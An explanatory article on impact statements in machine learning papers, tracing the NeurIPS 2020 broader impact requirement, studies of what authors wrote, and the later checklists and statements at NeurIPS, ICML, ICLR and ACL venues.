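# Impact Statements in Machine Learning Papers: The NeurIPS Broader Impact Requirement and X-Risk Sheets

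## What is an impact statement, and what did NeurIPS require in 2020?

An impact statement, or broader impact statement, is a passage in a research paper that discusses the good and bad effects the work could have on society. The best-known requirement to write one dates from 2020, when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest artificial intelligence conferences, required a statement in every submitted paper. The organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist a year later. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed the x-risk sheet, a stricter form for AI safety papers that deals with the risk of an AI catastrophe. People still disagree about whether these forms changed which projects researchers chose, whether a form can be used to distinguish progress in safety from general progress in AI, and whether authors simply learned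 to write a paragraph that would fit any paper.

### How conference peer review works

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas researchers in most other sciences publish in journals. The three conferences with the highest standing across the field are NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year and publishes the papers it accepts. Machine learning also has journals, which review papers on a rolling schedule, but researchers who publish in them still value a place at the conferences. For example, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled 88 journal papers for presentation at its December 2026 meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

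The calendar in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) shows the usual course of a submission. By 5 June authors uploaded a paper of at most eight pages. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, identified those with no real chance of acceptance, and the conference rejected them after senior area chairs had checked the choices. In July reviewers, who are researchers in the field and often authors themselves, each reviewed around four to six papers, writing a report on each and scoring it from 1 to 10. Authors then had a week in August to respond with a one-page rebuttal. Reviewers and area chairs discussed the rebuttals, area chairs proposed decisions, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, made the final decisions before authors were notified on 25 September. Authors whose papers were accepted submitted a final "camera-ready"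 version in October. ICML and ICLR follow much the same steps, though ICLR makes the reviews and discussion public as they happen.

The program chairs set the submission rules each year, and those rules affect many more people than the researchers whose papers are accepted. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. The 2020 conference accepted about a fifth of its submissions, but the same rules applied to the rest. Researchers commonly resubmit rejected papers to ICML or ICLR, where many of the same people write and review. In 2020 the chairs also expected every co-author to be available as a reviewer, so researchers could encounter a new requirement both when writing papers and when reviewing them. The rules also affected industry researchers. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst,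 Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly four in ten accepted papers had an author from a company, and 13% had one from Google. The rules don't cover work that companies keep private or preprints, which anyone can post on a public server without peer review. NeurIPS let researchers post preprints even while it was reviewing the same papers.

### Capabilities, safety and existential risk

General capabilities are how well an AI system does ordinary tasks, such as classifying, reasoning and planning. Much of the work at these conferences aims to improve them. Safety research aims to make systems less harmful, for example by making a model reliable on new inputs, finding out how it works internally, or keeping it acting as its developers intend. The two are hard to separate, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully can be both safer and more useful. Some safety researchers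 worry most about existential risks (x-risks), which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, most obviously through extinction. They think a paper that makes AI slightly safer but much more capable may leave the world worse off. The 2020 NeurIPS rule did not ask for a comparison of safety gains with capability gains. That year's list of subject areas included AI safety as one topic under "Social Aspects of ML", alongside fairness and privacy, and the people who had asked for a rule were mostly concerned about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs, lost privacy and faked video.

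### The 2018 proposal

A clear precursor to the rule was a blog post about peer review, published in March 2018 by twelve computing researchers from universities and companies, writing for the Future of Computing Academy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Later reissued as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) criticizes computing researchers for describing only the benefits of their work, and compares this to a medical literature that reports what a treatment cures but omits its side effects. It proposes a remedy that needs no new institution, in which peer reviewers should insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to support each claimed effect, good or bad, with earlier research or reputable journalism. The natural place for this discussion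 was a short section near the end of the paper, beside the usual remarks on limitations.

Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to interpret "reasonable" leniently at first. As a rough threshold, they suggest that papers should address any relevant harm that has received significant press coverage. A paper on a new blockchain system would have to discuss energy use, and one on automating home care would have to discuss the people who now do that work.

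If a paper will probably do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues would first have its authors name laws or further inventions that could turn the balance. If the harm would still outweigh the good, they want reviewers of grant proposals to be very critical, since the public should not pay for research that hurts it. They would still publish a finished paper, but they want the community to hold researchers to account for the projects they choose. Someone who keeps choosing anti-social projects should find it as hard to get a job or tenure as a plagiarist does.

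Under the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, reviewers judge whether a paper discloses its broader impacts honestly, and can reject it if it does not. For example, they would reject a paper that predicts illness from people's social media posts but doesn't mention privacy or insurance, because it misrepresents its impacts. A researcher could therefore publish harmful work by describing the harm candidly, while a beneficial paper could be rejected for leaving a harm out. The requirement is meant to influence research itself indirectly. Someone who designs a platform for paid online piecework, and knows she must write about its very low wages, has a reason to design it to pay more.

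The authors foresaw the main objections. One was that nobody can predict every use of a technology. They answered that researchers already make predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that some harms, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs, were obvious years ahead. That is a good answer for applied work but a much weaker one for, say, a theorem about optimisation, where nobody is promised any particular benefit. They also expected some researchers to fall back on boilerplate, text so general that it could appear in almost any paper in an area. They discouraged it, but held that it would still improve on papers that almost never considered harm. However, if readers take a stock paragraph as a sign that somebody has thought the matter through, saying nothing might have been better.

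### Older models

The section Hecht and colleagues proposed had a precedent in research funding. The US National Science Foundation, a large public funder of research, already judged grant applications on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) compare the NeurIPS rule with its forerunners and observe that funders tend to word this criterion in terms of public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

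In a British experiment, a funder required nanoscience researchers to submit a register of their project's environmental, health and societal risks with their grant application. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most kept to minor matters such as laboratory safety. In later interviews, these applicants said they lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. NeurIPS was about to ask a similar question of thousands of people with no more training in answering it.

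Institutional review boards are another model. These committees must usually approve research on human subjects before it starts, and they consider how a study may affect its participants. Even on that narrow question, different boards often reach different verdicts. A few computing conferences had added their own ethics checks for research on users and their data. In 2015 the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, debated at length a paper that had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without telling them. The committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy.

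Prunkl and colleagues compare these models with the NeurIPS rule. They define narrow effects as those of the research process itself, while broad effects also include the consequences of later uses.

| | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | all but very theoretical work | broad | both | late |
| Institutional review boards | human subjects | narrow | both | early |
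| ACM conference committees | varies | narrow | both | late |
| Funding bodies | all | broad | mainly good | early |

The last column matters most for what follows. A review board or a funder can still alter a project, but by the time an author writes a conference paper, the experiments are over and only the text and the next project can change.

### The rule of 2020

The NeurIPS program chairs announced the requirement in February 2020. In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), they told authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, covering its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", in order to provide "a balanced perspective". Authors were to take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. In a companion post, which Prunkl and colleagues quote, the organisers wrote about the field's growing influence on society and the need to consider nefarious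 uses and the consequences of failure.

The statement did not count toward a submission's eight pages of content and went on the additional pages with the references. There was some confusion over when authors had to write it. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) that statements would appear only in the camera-ready copies. But in its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) told them to include the statement in the version for review.

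In the same list, the chairs allowed authors to write that a discussion of impact was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the paper template let authors say that the section did not apply to them if they believed this was the case. This looser wording left the judgement entirely to the author.

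The chairs pointed those who did write a statement to the paper by Hecht and colleagues, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a published 191-word example. They suggested that authors with nothing to report write that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Authors whose work had an application could complete partly written sentences about its positive effects, its negative effects and what might follow if the system failed. These sentences made the task easier for people who had never done it, but also gave them wording to copy. Prunkl and colleagues warn that overly prescriptive guidance can produce boilerplate, while too little guidance leads to poor statements.

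Reviewers had to answer yes, no or only partially on their form to whether a paper adequately addressed the broader impact of the work, including its possible negative implications. The chairs didn't explain what counted as adequate beyond the wording of the call, although reviewers had a description of each of the ten grades for the overall score.

### Rejection on ethical grounds

The call for papers and the answers to authors seem to contradict each other about when a paper could be rejected. In the call, the chairs reserved the right to reject a submission for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". They had in mind methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, or that have harm or injury as a primary purpose. In the answers to authors, they said they could not reject a paper solely on the basis of its broader impact section.

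Both are true, because the call is about the research and the answer is about the passage describing it. The chairs also separated the two on the review form, which asked whether the statement was adequate and then whether the submission raised ethical concerns. Answering yes to the second question flagged the paper, but reviewers had to keep their score independent of the flag. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper went to people with expertise in both ethics and machine learning for a separate ethics review. Littman told VentureBeat that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from these people as well as from the technical reviewers. So a paper could be rejected for research designed to injure people, however well written its statement was, but not for a poor statement alone.

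The impact statement was not entirely separate from the acceptance decision. Prunkl and colleagues report that the chairs rejected four papers after ethics review and accepted others on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data. The statement could therefore become a condition of acceptance for a paper that had already been flagged. The chairs had ruled out rejecting a paper *solely* for its statement, and they told reviewers to keep the ethics flag out of the score, but they gave no such instruction about the adequacy of the statement. Littman had said that reviewers would assess technical contributions only, which suggests that the statement would not affect the score. Even so, authors with a borderline paper could not be certain, and Prunkl and colleagues still found the procedure ambiguous after the conference.

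### What the rule could be for

Prunkl and colleagues also complain that the organisers never made the precise purpose of the statements clear. This is a serious omission, because nobody can judge whether a rule has worked without knowing what it was meant to do. A rule like this could have at least four purposes, and each would need different evidence to assess.

The requirement might make authors think about harm while they write, which could do some good even if nobody reads the result. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, defended it to VentureBeat on these grounds. She said that products reach the market so quickly that researchers should have to take the time to reflect, and that her own education had given her little vocabulary for the subject. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto thought the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". The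 relevant evidence is what authors report about the exercise and whether their statements show any thought.

The statement might also inform readers. Researchers know the technical limits of their methods better than legislators or social scientists do, and a specific warning in 2020 might have given a regulator a few years' head start. To be useful in this way, the text has to be specific and candid, and somebody outside the field has to read it, whether or not writing it made the author reflect. Prunkl and colleagues give reasons to doubt that statements will be candid, because researchers are under pressure to stress benefits and companies that employ them have a commercial interest in playing down risks.

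A more ambitious aim is to influence which topics researchers choose, as Hecht and colleagues hoped when they wrote about incentives. Because the statement is written after the project, it can do this only if researchers think ahead and drop or reshape an idea whose impact they would not want to write about. Such cases are hard to find. Joe Redmon, who built a widely known object detection system, gave up computer vision research over its possible uses and spoke about this in the debate over the new rule, but he had quit without being required to write a statement. To credit the rule with a change of direction, one would need to know what the researcher would have done without it.

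Finally, a conference might want to stop harmful work. In 2020 the impact section could not do this, and the ethics review could do so only to a limited extent. Rejection keeps a paper out of the proceedings, but its authors still have their method and may post the paper as a preprint the same day. The organisers later put less weight on prohibition. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), the 2021 program chairs regarded ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive".

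These aims can conflict. Readers learn most from an author who describes the worst uses of her own method, but a reviewer may raise an ethics flag because of that description, and authors who want their papers accepted can anticipate this. The promise not to reject a paper for its impact section gave candid authors some protection, but it also meant that authors risked very little by writing almost nothing there.

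## What did authors write in 2020?

Most authors wrote a single paragraph. Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements of all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and found a mean length of 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was lower, at 138 words, because a few very long statements raised the mean. Lengths ranged from two words to 4,337. Authors who made some attempt at the task averaged 184 words, close to the organisers' 191-word example, which may have influenced how much they wrote.

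These figures cover only accepted papers, because the conference did not publish the statements of rejected ones. The published statements could also be improved after acceptance, up to the camera-ready deadline. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites the program chairs' figure that about 9% of all submissions had no impact section.

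### How many authors opted out?

Ashurst and colleagues estimate that 10% of papers opted out of the discussion, as the rules allowed for very theoretical or general work. They assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was an attempt, which settled 1,537 papers, and labelled the other 361 by hand. Of these, 140 had clearly opted out, 147 clearly had not, and 74 were ambiguous. One author expected no ethical aspects that were not "well understood by now", and a paper on transfer learning said that its method "brings risk" without elaborating. Others implied that the section did not apply to them and then mentioned a real-world use.

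They judged 45 of the 74 ambiguous statements to be opt-outs, which brought the total to 185 of 1,898 papers, or 9.7%. Counting none of the ambiguous statements would have given 140 opt-outs (7.4%), and counting all of them would have given 214 (11.3%), so the ambiguous cases don't change the overall result much.

The 60-word threshold could matter more, and it can only make the rate too low, because an 80-word statement counts as engagement even if it only explains that a theorem has no foreseeable consequences or consists of generalities. The share of papers with no real discussion of impact is probably well above 10%.

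Subject area made the largest difference:

| Main subject area | Papers | Mean length in words | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 117 | 25% |
| Optimisation | 125 | 118 | 24% |
| Applications | 283 | 203 | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 211 | 1% |
| All papers | 1,898 | 169 | 10% |

Theory and optimisation papers made up 17% of the total but more than two-fifths of the opt-outs. Three-quarters of theory authors still wrote a statement, although the organisers had in effect excused them. In social aspects of machine learning, one paper (1%) opted out.

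Among application papers, impact statements averaged 265 words in health and 255 in computational biology. Statements in the 96 computer vision papers averaged 166 words, slightly below the average for the whole conference. Those in natural language processing averaged 340 words, or 223 without the longest statement.

Employers and countries mattered less. Authors opted out in 11% of purely academic papers and 7% of purely industrial ones, but the 7% represents only eight papers. Statements were longer in papers whose authors all worked in the United States (182 words) than in papers whose authors all worked in China (135 words). Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics might differ between the two countries, but also that writing a discussion in English is easier for people who speak it every day. The language difference seems enough to explain a gap of two or three sentences.

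### Good effects and bad ones

Ashurst and colleagues checked whether authors gave good and bad effects equal attention by counting synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation" in each statement, excluding negated uses. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The gap was proportionally larger between "strength" (1.3) and "limitation" (0.6), and 63% of statements contained no synonym of "limitation".

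They describe these counts as a crude proxy. An author who writes that her method could be used in hospitals probably means this as a benefit, but the sentence contains none of the listed words. The count can also miss harms, since an author can describe mass surveillance in detail without using "negative" or any synonym. And an author who repeats the organisers' request for "positive and negative" outcomes adds one to each total without describing either kind.

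A difference of one word per statement is weak evidence by itself, but people who read the statements noticed the same tilt toward positive effects. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors left out negative effects, while others declared that there were none or mentioned them only briefly. Confusion about the task may be part of the cause, because grant applications use the same heading for public benefits. Ashurst and colleagues also found that some authors discussed only effects on their own technical field, only impacts that were new with their paper, or only what might happen within about six months. Some wrote about reproducibility instead, and others answered the prompts in the paper template one by one.

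Authors still wrote much more about harm than their predecessors had. Abeba Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) includes a study of 100 highly cited machine learning papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. Annotators read more than 3,500 sentences and found that 98% of the papers mentioned no negative potential and 71% mentioned no societal need. In 2020, 80% of impact statements contained at least one synonym of "negative". The comparison is rough, because the first study closely read highly cited papers and the second counted words across a whole conference, but the difference is too large for the methods to explain. A compulsory section can produce such a change even if authors don't think harder about their work.

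### Which effects authors named

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and sorted them into themes. Bias was the most common of the main societal concerns, appearing in 24% of statements, followed by the robustness and reliability of systems (21%) and privacy (19%). Interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's workings, came up in 10%, the environment in 10%, and labour in 6%. The figure for labour is surprisingly low, given that harm to workers was a standard example in the 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues.

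These percentages include every statement that touched on a theme, not only warnings. Engineers also try to improve robustness and interpretability, so an author can mention them to promote a method. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, found that some authors treated work on defending models against attack as inherently good and did not consider its limits or side effects.

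The word counts by Ashurst and colleagues give a similar ranking for the whole conference. "Bias", "biases" and "fairness" appeared a combined 884 times, "robust", "robustness" and "adversarial" 865 times, "privacy" 403 times and "safety" 202 times. These totals count every occurrence, so long statements affect them more than short ones. The longest statement uses "bias" or "biases" more than twenty times.

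Nanayakkara and colleagues also considered how specific authors were about consequences and how certain they were. The preprints that Boyarskaya and colleagues collected contain examples of the extremes. One group wrote that machine learning for robotics "has potential of revolutionizing technology in the unprecedented way", which would fit any paper on robotics. Another warned that their method could hurt people who earn money by labelling data on crowdsourcing sites, which names a group and a way of harming it. One paper's authors conceded that their method might confuse engineers if it failed but asserted that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Others called the impact of their theoretical work "difficult to ascertain". Boyarskaya and colleagues find such admissions encouraging, but they add that acknowledging uncertainty can become a pitfall, since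 an author can say that the future is hard to predict and stop there.

A later attempt to sort the statements by machine shows how much vocabulary they shared. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) first used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by similarity and labels each group with its typical words. It produced only two groups, both generic, and put 93.3% of the statements in the one labelled "learning, work, data". The paper then used its own tool, LLooM, in which a language model proposes and names the concepts. LLooM found some generic concepts too, but it also found specific ones such as energy conservation and privacy, so the statements evidently did raise specific concerns despite their similar wording.

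### Whom authors held responsible

NeurIPS asked authors about the effects of their work, and many also recommended ways to prevent the bad ones, which required them to say who should act. Nanayakkara and colleagues treat these recommendations as a separate theme. Boyarskaya and colleagues, who examined 35 accepted papers that were already public as preprints, found that authors persistently assigned the responsibility to practitioners and users. One group wrote that whether their work did good or harm "really depends on the motivation of the users". They also warned that some engineers might deliberately use the algorithm to damage the system they were designing. In both cases, the group attributed the danger to other people's bad intentions and left out their own choices in designing the algorithm.

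Other habits that Boyarskaya and colleagues criticise follow from the same view of research as neutral. Some authors weighed a possible harm against an unrelated benefit and stated the net result. For example, one paper's authors judged that the good done by foundational research on public datasets "far outweighs" downstream risks. Some counted the adoption of their method as a benefit in itself. Some who wrote theoretical papers considered themselves exempt, and some who wrote papers on fairness did not acknowledge that a fairness method could have unintended effects.

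They also give examples of better practice. Some authors discussed the effects on different groups of people separately, or recommended working with experts in the field of application. One team pointed out that automated methods like theirs could encourage people to rely too much on automation and to run compute-intensive searches for marginal improvements.

Boyarskaya and colleagues do not say how common each habit was, and 35 papers would be too few for a reliable estimate. Some authors may also have revised their statements before final publication. Sorting statements into good and bad is uncertain too, which would often be a problem for anyone grading them. The statement that left everything to the motivation of users also appears among the encouraging examples, because it discussed researchers, engineers and society in turn.

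They attribute the weaknesses to what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called failures of imagination, in which people cannot picture the future well enough to foresee what actually happens. Their example is a program that classifies the sentiment of text. Developers first built such programs to assess product reviews, and people later used them to predict suicidal intent. It is hard to blame an author for missing that use, but she could have warned, without imagining the future, that accuracy on product reviews is poor evidence of accuracy on anything else. They also cite David Collingridge's dilemma of control. The dilemma is that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences while it is still easy to change, and by the time the consequences are apparent, it is hard to change. On that view, even diligent authors would have missed a lot.

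### A detailed statement and an empty one

The longest statement is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model that could perform many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues chose to focus on harms, covering deliberate misuse, bias and, briefly, energy use. To study misuse, they monitored forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud, and asked professional threat analysts about state-sponsored groups. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2, the previous model, but no successful deployments. They judged that the threat from less skilled actors was not immediate, and predicted that researchers would eventually build models reliable and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more.

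To study bias, they ran experiments on the model. They gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probability that a word indicating a woman would follow with the probability of a word indicating a man. For 83% of the occupations, a male word was more likely. They then averaged the lean over all *n* occupations:

(1/*n*) Σ log [ P(female | context) / P(male | context) ]

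The result is zero if male and female words are equally likely on average, and negative if male words are more likely. It was −1.11 for the plain openings, −1.15 with "incompetent" before the occupation, and −2.14 with "competent" before it. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones in the plain version, and more than eight times as likely when the person was described as competent.

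They ran similar tests for race and religion, and found "violent" and "terrorism" among the words the model associated most with Islam. They cautioned that they had prompted the model to talk about these groups, so the results do not show how it would describe people in ordinary use. They also discussed energy use, reporting that training had taken several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with tens for the largest version of GPT-2, but that generating 100 pages of text with the trained model took around 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

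Few authors could have matched this. According to Ashurst and colleagues, some of the paper's authors contributed mainly by analysing these ethical questions. The paper was also unusually well suited to an impact statement, since its authors could test the product for some of the harms they were worried about.

The full impact statement in Joong-Ho Won's paper on a mathematical operator used in optimisation is "Not applicable". It complied with the rule as fully as OpenAI's statement did. The answer may well be right for a paper of that kind, but readers cannot tell whether Won considered possible uses and found none worth mentioning, or spent no time on the question. The same would be true of any opt-out without reasons, including those in papers where a harm was easy to foresee.

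### Existential risk

None of these studies measured how often authors mentioned existential or catastrophic risk. It is not among the categories that Nanayakkara and colleagues found in their sample. Ashurst and colleagues' list of the 30 most common words about societal impact includes "risk", "future" and "safety", but not "existential" or "catastrophic". The least frequent word on the list appeared 202 times, so each of the missing words could have appeared many times without making the list. "Safety" doesn't necessarily refer to these risks, since it could also mean the safety of a medical device or a warehouse robot.

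The studies that quote statements contain nothing closer to a discussion of existential risk. The GPT-3 paper had more space than any other but did not discuss it. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention disasters only to criticize authors who thought of harm solely in terms of war, government or mass disaster. One such paper described itself as academic and free of foreseeable risks "regarding defense, security, and other sensitive fields". These authors used large dangers as a reason to dismiss small ones, and gave no sign of having thought much about the large ones either.

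Authors had few examples of how to discuss existential risk. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (June 2020), Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They thought this was partly because computer science had no culture of evaluating the possible harms of new technologies in its publications. The organisers' prompts did not mention existential risk, and a researcher who worried about it might reasonably have thought that her paper on one training method would not measurably affect it. Authors' silence on the subject is therefore weak evidence about what they believed.

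### How authors went about it

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, asked researchers how they had written their statements. They distributed an anonymous questionnaire through Slack channels, email lists and social media. Fifty people answered, of whom 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The respondents were self-selected, and the survey collected no demographic data that could show whom they represented. Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for a result near 50%.

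Of the 37, 31 wrote the statement with their co-authors and without outside help. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. Almost half said it was not challenging. Among those who found it hard, some thought their theoretical work was so far from applications that the exercise was speculative, while others saw it as a "bureaucratic constraint" and did not take it seriously.

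Respondents' comments on the requirement range from gratitude to contempt. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", wrote one, and another admitted to not being "particularly rigorous about it". A third expected statements to become "pro forma with time", since authors could look to earlier papers for inspiration. Supporters of the rule valued the thinking it required, and one said it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Some respondents did not feel qualified to judge the broader impact of their work, and 92% said examples would have helped, though examples would presumably also have made the statements pro forma sooner.

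More than three-quarters of those who had submitted believed that reviewers ignored the statements. Almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would assess them, yet 43% were confident or very confident that theirs met the requirement. People can easily feel that they have written enough when they don't know the standard and doubt that anyone will read the statement.

Some reviewers clearly read the statements, contrary to the belief that nobody did. In the reviews of the GPT-3 paper that NeurIPS (2020) published, all four reviewers commented on the impact section. One thought that it "could constitute a great NeurIPS paper in itself", and another wanted more of it in the main text. But the paper won a best-paper award and its impact section was over 4,000 words long, so it is poor evidence of how reviewers usually treated the statements.

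The respondents' belief about what determined acceptance was nearly right. Prunkl and colleagues report that only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went to the ethics advisers, and that the conference asked for changes in seven cases. Most respondents who spent less than an hour on their statement had a paper accepted. NeurIPS rejected most submissions, so the survey evidently reached an unusually successful group, and it may have missed authors who spent even less time on their statements.

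## What replaced the 2020 statement, and has it become boilerplate?

NeurIPS required a separate impact section for only one year. Since 2021, NeurIPS authors have instead answered a checklist question about societal impact. ICML at first asked for a discussion only when a paper carried risks. It later required an impact statement in every paper, but gave authors a ready-made sentence to use when they had nothing particular to discuss.

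### From a section to a checklist question

The 2021 program chairs announced the change in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). After reading authors' feedback on the 2020 conference, listening to a workshop on broader impacts and consulting researchers inside and outside the field, they concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs also wanted authors to think about these matters earlier, so they put the checklist in the paper template. It combined societal impact with reproducibility, limitations and research ethics. The chairs called the 2020 statements "a huge step forward" and did not mention boilerplate or suggest that the statements had failed.

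The chairs described the 2021 question as a prompt to reflect only on negative impacts. ICML based its 2023 guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist, and its version of the question begins "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts", with disinformation, privacy and fairness as examples. NeurIPS authors could answer yes, no or "n/a", with an optional short justification. The chairs generally preferred yes but would not reject a paper for answering no.

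The discussion of societal impacts now counted toward the page limit, unlike the 2020 section. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts first. They could not enforce this, and most authors can easily fill an extra page with another experiment. Accepted papers could also be published without the checklist, so a reader might find neither a discussion nor a reason for its absence.

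NeurIPS has since made the checklist stricter. Its 2026 paper template (NeurIPS, 2026) requires a justification of one or two sentences for every answer, even "n/a". NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper and rejects papers without one before review. The impact question now asks whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts", wording already in use in 2024. An author who discusses only the benefits of her work should therefore answer no.

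Under the template's guidelines, authors who choose "n/a" are declaring that their work has no societal impact, and must explain why. The guidelines acknowledge that many papers are foundational, and require authors to point out a harm only if there is "a direct path to any negative applications". For example, an author who improves the quality of generative models can reasonably mention deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings, but an author who develops a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that people could use it to train deepfake models faster. Authors should consider harms that could arise when the technology works properly, when it gives wrong results, and when it is misused.

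These instructions are much clearer than those of 2020, but also narrower. Researchers concerned about existential risk often worry about general methods that make every kind of system more capable. Under the optimisation example, researchers who develop such methods need not discuss what others do with them. The guidelines' examples of harm include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and breaches of privacy or security, but not catastrophe, so an author concerned about catastrophe would have to raise it unprompted.

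In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they do not need a section titled "broader impacts". They should still consider negative impacts and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, including the supplementary material, but the discussion may not take the paper over its nine-page limit. Appendices don't count toward that limit, so an author who is short of space can put the discussion there, though the template describes appendices as "optional reading" for reviewers.

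### ICML's ready-made sentence

ICML's 2022 *Publication Ethics* rules required authors to explain their decisions and possible mitigations whenever a method, application or dataset carried risks. By February 2024, ICML had introduced a compulsory impact statement. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quoted the new rule and called the sentence that came with it "boiler-plate".

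ICML kept the 2020 NeurIPS format after NeurIPS had given it up. Its call for papers for the 2026 conference still required a statement of the work's potential broader impact, described it in almost the same words NeurIPS had used in 2020, and linked to advice written for NeurIPS authors that year. The statement goes in a separate section before the references and does not count toward the page limit.

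ICML added an exemption for papers whose consequences are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". Their authors may use ICML's standard text verbatim, describing the paper as "work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning" and acknowledging "many potential societal consequences", "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML also encourages them to consider whether their paper needs more, because "this statement will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". Ethics reviewers would then see that the authors had found nothing worth highlighting. These reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases.

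The ICML 2025 template contains the same text and warning. The only notable difference is that it has "none which we feel" where the 2026 call has "none of which we feel".

Other ICML rules limit when the ready-made text is appropriate. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data, though they need not comprehensively cover speculative uses of general-purpose methods. If a dataset contains copyrighted material, they should address this in the impact statement. Someone who trains an image generator on copyrighted photographs, for example, should not use the standard text alone. ICML exempts position papers, which argue for a view about the field, from the impact statement because the paper itself should explain the impact.

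### ICLR and the ACL conferences

ICLR does not require an impact statement. For its 2027 conference, whose papers were due in September 2026, ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to one page, outside the page limit, for papers that may raise questions under its code of ethics. The suggested topics include harmful applications, research on human subjects, conflicts of interest and legal compliance, so a statement can discuss how the researchers did the work without mentioning its effects on society.

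The language technology conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted a checklist, which ACL Rolling Review, their submission system, based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. In question A2, authors state whether they discussed any potential risks of their work. Those who answer yes give the section of the paper, and those who answer no give a reason. Reviewers can't treat a justified no as grounds for rejection, but the organisers reject submissions that systematically leave out both sections and reasons.

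These answers became public in 2025, starting with EMNLP, one of the ACL conferences. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers wanted other researchers to see how authors had handled ethical questions, and hoped authors would think more carefully if they knew the whole community could read their answers.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise* (2026) finds that, in the checklists of 3,124 EMNLP 2025 papers, authors complied more with the questions on reproducibility than with those on ethics and societal impact. More than half disregarded the risk question. As far as the researchers know, authors were aware when they submitted that their answers would be public. Publication was therefore not enough to make most authors discuss risks. It may have persuaded some, but nobody can tell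 how many without comparable figures for the years when the answers were private.

The paper counts disregard for A2 as a failure of public duty, which is too harsh for at least some of these authors. The checklist lets authors answer no if they give a reason, and a study of verb endings may have no risk worth discussing. For the rest, the paper plausibly explains that authors skip reflection because the form does not reward it.

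The rules at the four venues now differ considerably:

| Venue | What authors must provide | Where a discussion goes | What authors with little to discuss can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | a checklist answer with a short reason | anywhere, within the page limit | answer "no" or "n/a" and explain |
| ICML 2026 | an impact statement | its own section, outside the limit | use the standard text |
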